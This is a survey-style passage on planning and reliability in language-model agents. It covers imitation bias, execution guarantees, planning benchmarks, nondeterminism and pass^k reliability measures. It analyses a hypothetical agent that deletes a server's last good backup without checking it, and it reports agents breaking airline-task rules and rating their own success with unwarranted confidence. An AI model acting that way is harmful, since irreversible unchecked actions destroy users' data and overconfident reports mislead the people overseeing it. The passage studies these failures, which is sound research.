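They illustrate the damage with five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which one is best plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best starts by giving each machine a 0.20 probability of being the best. The two formulas give the following probabilities that the first machine the model plays is the best one.

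| Result of the first play | Treated as the expert's choice | Treated as its own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Does not pay out | 0.33 | 0.08 |

With the wrong formula, the model becomes more confident in a machine after losing on it. Each play multiplies the odds in favour of that machine over any other by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to play the best machine as any other. A loss divides the odds by only 3, so they double with every losing play. Ortega and colleagues published three simulated runs of 20 plays with this formula, and the model settled on a wrong machine in two of them. In one, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times in all. With the right formula, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run.

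The fault could occur on the server if the administrators in the records had always checked the new backup before deleting the old one, but had never recorded the check. Every deletion in the records would then have ended well. After deleting the old backup on its own initiative, the model would treat the new one as certainly sound, although the probability is still 0.9, and might go on to delete other copies.

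A language model's own output can mislead it in the same way within a single answer. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a model has too little information to identify who wrote a research paper and outputs a guess, "Maxwell". People who write a name like that usually know it is right, so once the name is in the text, the model may continue as if Maxwell certainly wrote the paper.

The size of the effect depends on how much the environment reveals. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that has learned from drivers who slow down when the forecast warns of ice. The car does not receive the forecast and might conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. This hardly matters if the road surface is easy to see. The error is largest when the expert's actions reveal a lot about the hidden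 fact and the environment's responses reveal little. One such case is a deletion that produces no error message whether or not the new backup works.

Ortega and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, letting the model act during training while an expert says at each point what they would have done. The expert must know the hidden facts and be available throughout. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough, but only with infinitely many recordings of infinite length, in which the hidden fact never changes and every action recurs endlessly in every state. Recordings of server administration cannot meet that condition, because some actions, such as deleting a particular backup, cannot be repeated endlessly.

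### Imitating the winners, round after round

A second fault appears even when nothing is hidden from the model. In the three-card game of Douglas and colleagues, playing three diamonds always wins, while opening with a heart wins half the time. A model that imitates random players who won still opens with a heart two-thirds of the time.

In this example, the most likely action and the best action differ. The model wins with probability 2/3 if it samples its opening, but only 1/2 if it always plays its most likely opening.

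The remedy is to retrain the model repeatedly on the games it wins. Each round multiplies the probability of an action by the chance of winning after it, then rescales:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of winning after the action

In its own games, the model always wins after opening with a diamond and wins half the time after opening with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it opens with a diamond.

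| Whose play | Opens with a diamond | Wins when sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model imitating random winners | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round on its own wins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first step makes the opening worse, from 1/2 to 1/3, but the model still wins more often than the random players because it never wastes an opening diamond. After two rounds of retraining, the better opening is also the most likely one, and a model that always chose its most likely action would win every game.

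Progress is slower when the actions' chances of winning are closer. In the server example, if a win means a correct ending, deleting wins with probability 0.9 and checking first always wins. The model starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of deleting, and each round multiplies these odds by 0.9, so checking becomes the more likely action only after 28 rounds. If the new backups were sound on 99% of servers, deleting would win with probability 0.99 and the change would take 293 rounds.

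### What retraining removes and what it leaves

Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit for a finite task with a visible state, a fixed starting state, and a win or a loss at the end. The proof requires every action to have a nonzero probability at the start, because a model that never tries the check cannot learn to check by imitating its own wins. It also assumes that each round computes the new probabilities exactly, whereas a real model has to estimate them from a limited number of games.

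The paper gives a separate, simpler proof for the stock trader's fault. When the model trades at random and real markets respond, half of its trades lose money. A model retrained on these results learns the true chance of a profit, because the random trades, unlike the trader's, do not depend on the hidden fact. The proof requires that the hidden fact be drawn afresh, independently of the model's action, and that the model see the real outcome.

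Correct predictions do not supply the missing information, however. The retrained trader correctly predicts that it has an even chance of a profit, but that chance does not improve. In an experiment with a padlock of 15 switches, Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, but the other five varied, and the records did not reveal their settings. Because the experts knew the code, the model learned to predict that the lock would open as soon as it had set the last switch. Retraining on its own attempts reduced a measure of this false prediction from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's accuracy at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Training on random attempts alone gave 0.05%, so the experts' records were still useful.

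An experiment with noughts and crosses tested the other fault. A small model learned from all 255,168 possible games, then imitated winners against an opponent that moved at random. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, it averaged 0.71 when it moved first. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.82 and then 0.83. According to the theorem, the difference between the model's ordinary play and its play when imitating winners should eventually vanish, but it did not shrink consistently in those two rounds.

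Neither proof covers an agent that acts over many steps with a hidden state, and Douglas and colleagues did not test full-sized language models. Still, the results help explain why reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tool use should improve agents in a way more imitation data would not. The agent is trained on the results of its own commands, so its early choices come to reflect how well it will act later, rather than how well the people who wrote its training text would have acted.

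In this way, the agent learns the best action for its training environments. Suppose the new backup was damaged on only 0.5% of the training servers. Deleting at once would then be worth 9.45 on average and checking first 8.95, so a perfectly trained agent would learn to delete at once. On a server where 10% of new backups are damaged, deleting at once is worth −1 on average. If nothing in the prompt distinguishes this server from those in training, the agent has no basis for acting differently.

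## What an execution guarantee is, and how it is lost

An *execution guarantee* is a proof that carrying out an agent's output will have a stated property, given stated assumptions about the world. For example, a guarantee might be that a plan will leave a sound backup, provided that the check is accurate and `rm` deletes only the file it names. Training can make an agent succeed on servers like the ones it practised on, but even success on 10,000 servers is evidence, rather than proof, that it will keep a sound backup on the next one.

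### Guarantees about plans and about planners

Some guarantees concern a single plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two. A plan is *executable* if every action is permitted when its turn comes, and *valid* if it also reaches the goal. For the person behind the locked door, "get keys, drop keys" is executable but not valid.

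Other guarantees concern the procedure that finds the plans. A procedure is *sound* if it returns only valid plans, *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and *optimal* if it returns the best plan by some measure, such as the number of steps. Soundness alone is of little use, since a program that never returns anything is sound. A program that tries every sequence of actions, shortest first, and returns the first valid one is sound and complete and finds the shortest plan. But with ten actions available at each step, it may have to try about 10²⁰ sequences to find a plan of 20 steps.

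Optimal planners search fewer alternatives by using a heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose the planner has found a plan that costs 12. It can drop an unfinished alternative that has already cost 9 if the heuristic estimates the remaining cost at 3 or more, because the total cannot then be below 12. If the heuristic sometimes overestimates, the dropped alternative might have led to the lowest-cost plan.

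A time limit doesn't affect a planner's soundness, but it can make the planner incomplete, because completeness usually assumes unlimited time and memory. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave the planner Fast Downward ten minutes for each of 93 problems. It solved 91 and returned no plan for the other two, and every action in its plans was executable.

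### When the outcome is uncertain

If an action can have several outcomes, a plan may need branches ("if the backup is damaged, stop") and loops. The usual classification, which Cimatti and colleagues set out in 2003, has three grades:

- A *weak* plan may reach the goal, because at least one possible course of events leads there.
- A *strong* plan reaches the goal whatever happens.
- A *strong cyclic* plan may have to repeat some steps, but it can always still succeed. It therefore reaches the goal eventually, as long as an attempt that can succeed does not fail forever.

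If the probabilities are known, a guarantee can also state that the plan reaches the goal with probability at least p. The table applies these ideas to the server.

| Plan | Frees space | Keeps a sound backup | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | Always | With probability 0.9 | With probability 0.9 |
| Stop | Never | Always | Never |
| Check, then delete only if sound | With probability 0.9 | Always | With probability 0.9 |

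"Check, then delete only if sound" is a strong plan for keeping the data, but only a weak plan for both keeping the data and freeing disk space. It is as likely to achieve both goals as deleting at once. If one plan meets a guarantee of "both, with probability at least 0.9", so does the other, even though deleting at once destroys data when it fails and checking first leaves the disk full.

No plan without the check can guarantee both free space and safe data. The agent sees the same thing whether the new backup is sound or damaged, so it must follow the same plan in both cases. Deleting the old backup loses the data if the new one is damaged, and keeping it leaves the disk full. Choosing at random does not help, since either choice can still go wrong. Even with the check, the agent cannot guarantee both, because if the new backup is damaged, it can free space only by deleting the last good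 copy.

Suppose the agent could also replace the newer backup with a fresh one, which is again sound with probability 0.9. It could check the newer backup, replace it if it is damaged, and repeat, deleting the old backup only after a check shows that the newer one is sound. This plan is strong cyclic for both aims, and the probability that it needs more than three checks is 0.001. If a faulty disk damaged every new backup, the loop would never end, but the agent would still lose no data.

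### Why a language model's output has no such proof

The argument that language models lose these guarantees can be put in four steps.

1. An execution guarantee is a theorem about every output of a procedure, relative to a model of the world.
2. A planner has such a theorem because it checks every action and the goal against its model as it builds a plan.
3. A language model builds a command from token probabilities. Nothing in this process compares the command with a model of what commands require and do.
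4. So no such theorem covers the command.

The conclusion goes slightly too far, because the premises show only that the planner's proof does not carry over, and another proof might exist. But ordinary sampling without truncation is provably unsound, since the model can output any string, including every invalid plan.

A guarantee of success with probability at least p could still be true, but proving it would require an upper limit on the total probability of invalid outputs for every prompt the guarantee covers. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues does not provide this, because it gives only a lower limit on the error rate.

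### Guarantees that rest on a wrong model

A planner's guarantee also fails if its model is wrong. If `rm` on the server only moves files to a trash folder, a planner can return a plan that is valid according to its model but frees no space. A planner can't guarantee that a plan will work on a server that nobody has modelled.

This objection is correct, so using a language model in such places gives up less. But a conditional guarantee is useful even when a plan fails. If a valid plan goes wrong, one of the assumptions must be false. An engineer can look for it, and a single correction applies to every later plan. When a language model's plan goes wrong, the cause may be a false assumption, a forgotten precondition or an unlucky sample.

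A guarantee can depend on many assumptions. In *LeanPlan* (2026), language models write heuristics for an optimal planner and proofs that the heuristics never overestimate, and a program called Lean checks the proofs. The proofs hold only for tasks that meet certain conditions, which can exclude some of the test tasks. They also depend on Lean and the program that reads the problem description working correctly.

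### Proving something about a network

A network with fixed parameters is a mathematical function, so in principle one can prove things about it. With greedy decoding and exactly repeatable arithmetic, it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For a small enough family of problems, a researcher could run every prompt and check every answer. For example, five labelled blocks can form 501 arrangements of stacks, which gives about 251,000 pairs of a starting arrangement and a goal. If a model solved them all, this would prove that it solves every five-block problem in the wording tested.

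With ten blocks, there are about 59 million arrangements and 3.5 × 10¹⁵ pairs of arrangements, so a proof would have to use the network's structure, as the proof for forward search uses the steps of the search. The objection is right that a guarantee is possible, but a user does not have one until somebody supplies the proof.

Such proofs are much easier for a short program that a language model has written. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol write programs that solve every problem of a given type. In one type, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he must tighten loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. The solution is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut.

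GPT-5.6-Sol also had to prove that, for every problem meeting the stated constraints, the program takes only permitted actions and its final state satisfies the goal. Lean checked the proof. Stein and colleagues obtained a program and a valid proof for 12 of 13 problem types, but the model produced no complete proof for the thirteenth. The theorems hold for these programs, whoever wrote them, and do not cover anything the model writes later.

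### Succeeding more often without a guarantee

A method without guarantees may still solve more problems than one with them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that the best language model now does. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some had as many as 477 blocks to stack or 470 lift passengers to deliver.

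Each language model received the complete PDDL description, a checklist of common mistakes and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt at each task and no tools. A separate validator, VAL, checked every plan. In the 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved none.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, so a model could no longer use words like "drive" or "truck" to infer what an action or object was. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, three fewer than the best planner.

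In the 2025 results, the two kinds of system perform differently on particular problems. The planner in this table is LAMA, which had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Serving sandwiches | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Painting floor tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 35 | 28 |
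| Directing planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Pushing boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Tightening nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 204 | 205 | 152 |

The nuts-and-spanners problem is the one Stein and colleagues studied. One short strategy solves every case, and GPT-5 may have found it, whereas LAMA had to search for each plan separately. On the rover problem, LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks as GPT-5.

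The language models needed far more resources to run than LAMA, which used one processor core. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1, another model they tested, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory.

### Invalid plans and missing plans

Comparing Gemini's 245 successes with the planner's 234 leaves out how each system fails. The planner returned no plan in all 126 of its failures, because a sound planner never returns an invalid one. Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many of Gemini's 115 failures were invalid plans and how many were missing plans.

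The difference matters if somebody carries out the plans without checking them. Suppose a solved task earns 1, a missing plan earns 0 and an invalid plan loses L. If all 115 failures were invalid plans, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be ahead only if 245 − 115L were greater than 234, so L would have to be below about 0.1. By comparison, a wrong deletion on the server loses ten times what a right one gains. In the experiment, VAL rejected the invalid plans, so the model and validator together were sound.

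Other studies suggest that older models failed mostly by producing invalid plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models on 50 tasks across five domains, including ten tasks with no solution. When the models wrote complete plans for the solvable tasks, 89% of the failed plans contained an action that was not permitted at that point in the plan. Only 1.3% of the outputs were unreadable. The models wrongly declared a task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, including attempts where they acted step by step.

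Goebel and Zips found more missing plans among reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 solved 63% of their 93 problems and sometimes wrongly concluded that a problem had no solution. Two Gemini models reached their output limit before finishing some plans. In a domain where a robot mixes drinks, o1's plans averaged 79 actions, of which the robot could carry out 45 before one broke a rule, so a person using such a plan would discover the mistake partway through.

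*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compares plans from language models with plans from a search program on tasks that involve software tools. After one chance to repair the plan, gpt-oss-20b still had an invalid plan in 23% of turns and GPT-5 mini in 4%. The search found no plan or reached a limit in 11% of turns. So a better model can produce invalid plans less often than a search program fails to produce a plan.

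In the same study, the search's success rate was still 9.8 percentage points higher on tasks where the language models never produced an invalid plan. Some of the models' valid plans changed things unnecessarily or in the wrong order. A validator checks only what is in its own model, so it can pass a plan that does not do what the user wanted.

### Three ways to lose a guarantee

A guarantee can fail because part of the state is hidden, because nobody knows the transition function, or because nothing checks the output.

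| Situation | Hidden state | Unknown transitions | Unchecked output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a complete problem description | No | No | No |
| Planner on the server, with a correct model of its commands | Yes | No | No |
| Language model with a complete problem description | No | No | Yes |
| Language model on the server | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hidden state weakens the guarantee but doesn't eliminate it. An agent that knows what its commands do can still guarantee that the data on the server stays safe, but not that it will also free space. Unknown transitions weaken the guarantee further. If `rm` might move files to a trash folder, the agent cannot guarantee that deleting anything will free space, and if the check might delete files, even checking is unsafe. A planner faces both problems as soon as it acts outside its written model.

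Only the unchecked output comes from using a language model instead of a planner, although other learned policies and hurried administrators also produce unchecked output. The experiments of Corrêa and colleagues isolate this loss because the prompt contained the whole state and every rule, so hidden state and unknown transitions could not have caused a model's invalid plans.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues show that the loss can grow when a model acts step by step. In one version of their test, the model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it could look up the rules and the current state at any time, but the first action that was not permitted ended the task. An agent could have matched its score from the first version by writing a complete plan and then carrying it out, but the agents did much worse. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks in the best version with complete plans, and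 at most 40% when it acted step by step.

The agents looked up the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. The likely cause, according to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, is that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. Having the same model criticise each action in a second call did not improve the results.

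### The claim that language models cannot plan

For several years, guarantees seemed a secondary question because language models had low success rates. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 63%. When the same problems had disguised names, no model solved even 5%, and telling GPT-4 what the names meant raised its score only to 10%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that such models mostly retrieve plans resembling those in their training text, and that retrieval alone cannot solve planning in general.

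The evaluation treated OpenAI's o1, which generates a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, as a different kind of system. An early version, o1-preview, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. It cost $42 per 100 problems. Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in either form, in about a quarter of a second each, and guaranteed that every answer was correct.

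The doubts about whether language models can plan have not held up. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves more tasks than the best classical planner in a much harder test, and disguising the names lowers its score by 14 tasks out of 245. Even the 2025 models wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps. GPT-3.5's score of zero, however, fits the original doubts about models that answer without long reasoning.

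The objections about cost and guarantees still hold, and the one about guarantees never depended on the success rate. A model that solved all 600 problems would have shown only that it can solve those 600, whereas Fast Downward's guarantee also covers problems that nobody has tried.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether o1-preview could recognise that a problem has no solution. A planner can establish this by searching every reachable state and finding that none satisfies the goal. o1-preview identified 27 of 100 impossible block problems as impossible. It returned an empty plan for 19 and a complete, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. When the names were random, it identified 16% of the impossible problems and declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised an impossible task in 8.9% of attempts.

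### Two planning abilities

Recognising an impossible task may need a different ability from writing a valid plan. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for separate abilities in eleven open-weight models' answers to 1,040 planning questions. The questions covered eight tasks, such as predicting the result of an action or deciding whether a fact could ever become true.

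They compared several statistical models of the answers. The simplest one that fitted well gave each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The chance of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities for the two abilities, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.19, and perfecting the stronger ability raises it only to 0.20.

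Huang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. *Operational reasoning* is working out whether an action is possible now and what it would change. It improved with larger models and longer reasoning. *Structural enumeration* is reasoning about the whole set of states that a series of actions could reach, and it hardly improved with either. It includes finding *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every plan, such as having the keys in the example of the locked door.

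In a test of this interpretation, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on questions about whether a state could be reached rose from 57% to 70% when it was given a correct list of reachable states. When the model instead had to write a program to produce such a list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly or listed the wrong states. A misleading list of the same kind also made the answers worse, so the improvement came from the list's content, not from the extra text.

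This division would help explain why a model can write long valid plans and still fail to recognize when a task is impossible. Each step of a valid plan depends on what is permitted now and what changes next, whereas a task is impossible only if every sequence of actions fails. However, the largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that larger proprietary models may have structural abilities that these lack.

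## Repeating the same task: determinism, consistency and reliability

Many of the tests described so far gave a model or agent one attempt at each task, but a deployed agent often faces the same task repeatedly. For example, an agent may have to free up space on a server's disk every few weeks. It may do this safely one month and destroy data the next, even with the same instructions.

### Four properties

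An agent is *deterministic* if the same input always produces the same output, token for token. Greedy decoding with exactly repeatable arithmetic is deterministic. A deterministic agent can still behave differently from one day to the next if its prompt includes the date, because the date changes the input.

An agent is *consistent* if it gets the same result on every run. An agent that sometimes writes `rm old_backup.tar` and sometimes `rm -f old_backup.tar` is not deterministic, but it is consistent, because both commands delete the old backup.

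A result is *correct* in the same sense that an action is, so an agent that deletes the old backup without checking the new one gets a correct result whenever the new backup happens to be sound.

An agent is *reliable* if it is dependably correct under ordinary variation, such as a reworded request, a different order of files or a tool that times out. A reliable agent on the server checks the new backup however the user phrases the request, and repeats the check if the first one times out. An agent that always deletes at once may be deterministic and consistent, but it loses the data on one server in ten.

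### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same prompt can give different answers even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should always produce the same one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers.

Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, and adding the terms in a different order slightly changes the scores. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

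A computer that repeats the same additions in the same order gets the same result, so something must change the order for results to differ. The main cause is that a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rejects another common explanation, that graphics processors run many calculations in parallel and combine the results in whatever order they finish, because a language model's calculations typically do not combine results that way.

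Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes this. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. LMSYS used the same approach to train Qwen3-8B twice by reinforcement learning and got identical training curves. However, answers can still change if a provider updates the model or its hidden instructions without changing the product's name.

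Determinism also doesn't make a model's answers correct. If a model solves a task in 70% of sampled runs, a deterministic version in an unchanging environment will get the same result every time, and that result may well be failure.

### What an average success rate hides

Two measures describe repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If p is the chance of success on a given task and the attempts are independent, then

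pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all tasks

pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks

The table shows three agents with the same average success rate.

| Chance of success on each task | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 70% | 97% | 34% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 50% on the rest | 70% | 94% | 43% |
| 100% on seven tasks in ten, 0% on the other three | 70% | 70% | 70% |

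A user of the last agent can find out which tasks it fails at and give those to somebody else. The first agent may fail at any task, but trying again usually helps if something can recognise the successful attempt and the failures do no harm. A programmer with a good set of tests can therefore rely on pass@k. On the server, a second attempt does not help if the first deleted the last good backup, so pass^k is the relevant measure.

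Since nobody knows p, researchers run each task m times and count the successes, c. The standard estimates are

pass@k = the average of 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = the average of C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If seven of ten runs succeed, there are 120 ways to choose three of the runs, and in 35 of them all three succeeded, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 0.29. Simply cubing 0.7 gives 0.34. That method is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

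### Coding agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on 500 reported problems in real programs, taken from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and checked their fixes with automated tests. They ran every combination of three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on each problem.

The table shows two of these combinations. The last column gives what pass^5 would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

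| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |

Both agents are much more consistent than you would expect from the last column, so they must solve some tasks almost always and others almost never. But in five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview would still succeed at least once and fail at least once on about 37% of the tasks, and Devstral-2 on about 27%.

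Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate with the nano-agent scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, although it made no significant difference to Devstral-2.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two runs at temperature zero diverged when Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then the model planned to search for the relevant class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. The trivial difference in the wording of the plans led to different commands, which returned different information.

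Such differences also make test scores unreliable. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of two points may be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs for each agent has to be at least

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ ÷ Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of two points takes nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36.

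### Desktop agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An agent using GPT-5 attempted each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

To see how much of this came from randomness in the model, they ran three smaller models at temperature zero with software that removes the effect of batch size.

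| Model | pass^3 with sampling | pass^3 when deterministic | pass@1 when deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 29.3% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 29.0% |

Determinism helped two models and hurt the third. For all three, pass^3 was still well below pass@1, so some tasks succeeded on one run and failed on another. If the model is deterministic, such differences must begin in the environment, for example with a window that takes longer to load. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 56%.

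Vague instructions were another cause of inconsistency. If a request has several reasonable readings, an agent may choose a different one each time, and only some of them will satisfy the user. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grading program would check, pass^3 rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5.

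In another version, when the agent failed, a simulated user who could see the grading results told it what it had misunderstood, and it could try again up to five times. Pass^3 for Kimi 2.5 rose to 63%, compared with 50% when the agent learned only that it had failed. Both figures depend on having a grader and being able to repeat a failed task.

The researchers also tried to make the agents follow a more consistent strategy by writing a plan based on what had worked and failed in earlier runs. After two rounds, pass^3 rose from 58% to 65% for GPT-5 and from 38% to 42% for Kimi 2.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 67% to 63% after the first round, then rose to 66% after the second.

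### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated runs under the same conditions measure consistency, which is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) added other kinds of variation, drawing on standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

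The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with probability 0.2, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

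| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether five runs agree in outcome, in the mix of actions, in their order and in the resources used |
| Robustness (3) | How much success falls after tool failures, changes of format and rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether confidence matches the average success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
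| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded.

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that fails every time therefore gets the highest possible score. Rabanser and colleagues intended this because they wanted a measure that does not repeat the success rate. But a high score alone does not show that an agent is trustworthy, and a rising score may mean that the agent has become worse.

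### What the fifteen models did

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while success rates rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and very small on GAIA.

All the models had low outcome consistency, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to use the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Another reason may be that smaller models fail the same tasks consistently. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent failure likely explains why some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks.

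Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but they were more sensitive to rewording. Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models in the airline tasks, but it hurt several models much more on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search.

Newer models, especially Claude models, were better at estimating their average chance of success, but all the agents were still overconfident on the airline tasks. They had more difficulty identifying which tasks they had failed. For most models on the airline tasks, keeping only the results with the highest confidence was no better than keeping results at random. On GAIA, most models could partly distinguish their successes from their failures, but this ability had not noticeably improved and was worse in some of the newest models. These confidence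 ratings would therefore give little help to a user who wanted to check only the doubtful results.

Newer models also broke far fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

The evidence is limited because each benchmark used a single scaffold, and 26 airline tasks are too few to reveal rare disasters. The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and GPT-4o is older than many of the models it judged. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that testing at temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents in settings where a higher temperature gives the best success rate.

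The study's newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest. *HAL*, a broader leaderboard from the same Princeton University group, has paused adding new models.

### Newer models and consistent failure

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 13 more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 tasks in industrial quality control. In these tasks, each analysis is valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, standard indices of how well a factory process keeps within its limits are meaningless if the process is unstable. An agent that finds instability should therefore look for its cause instead of computing the indices.

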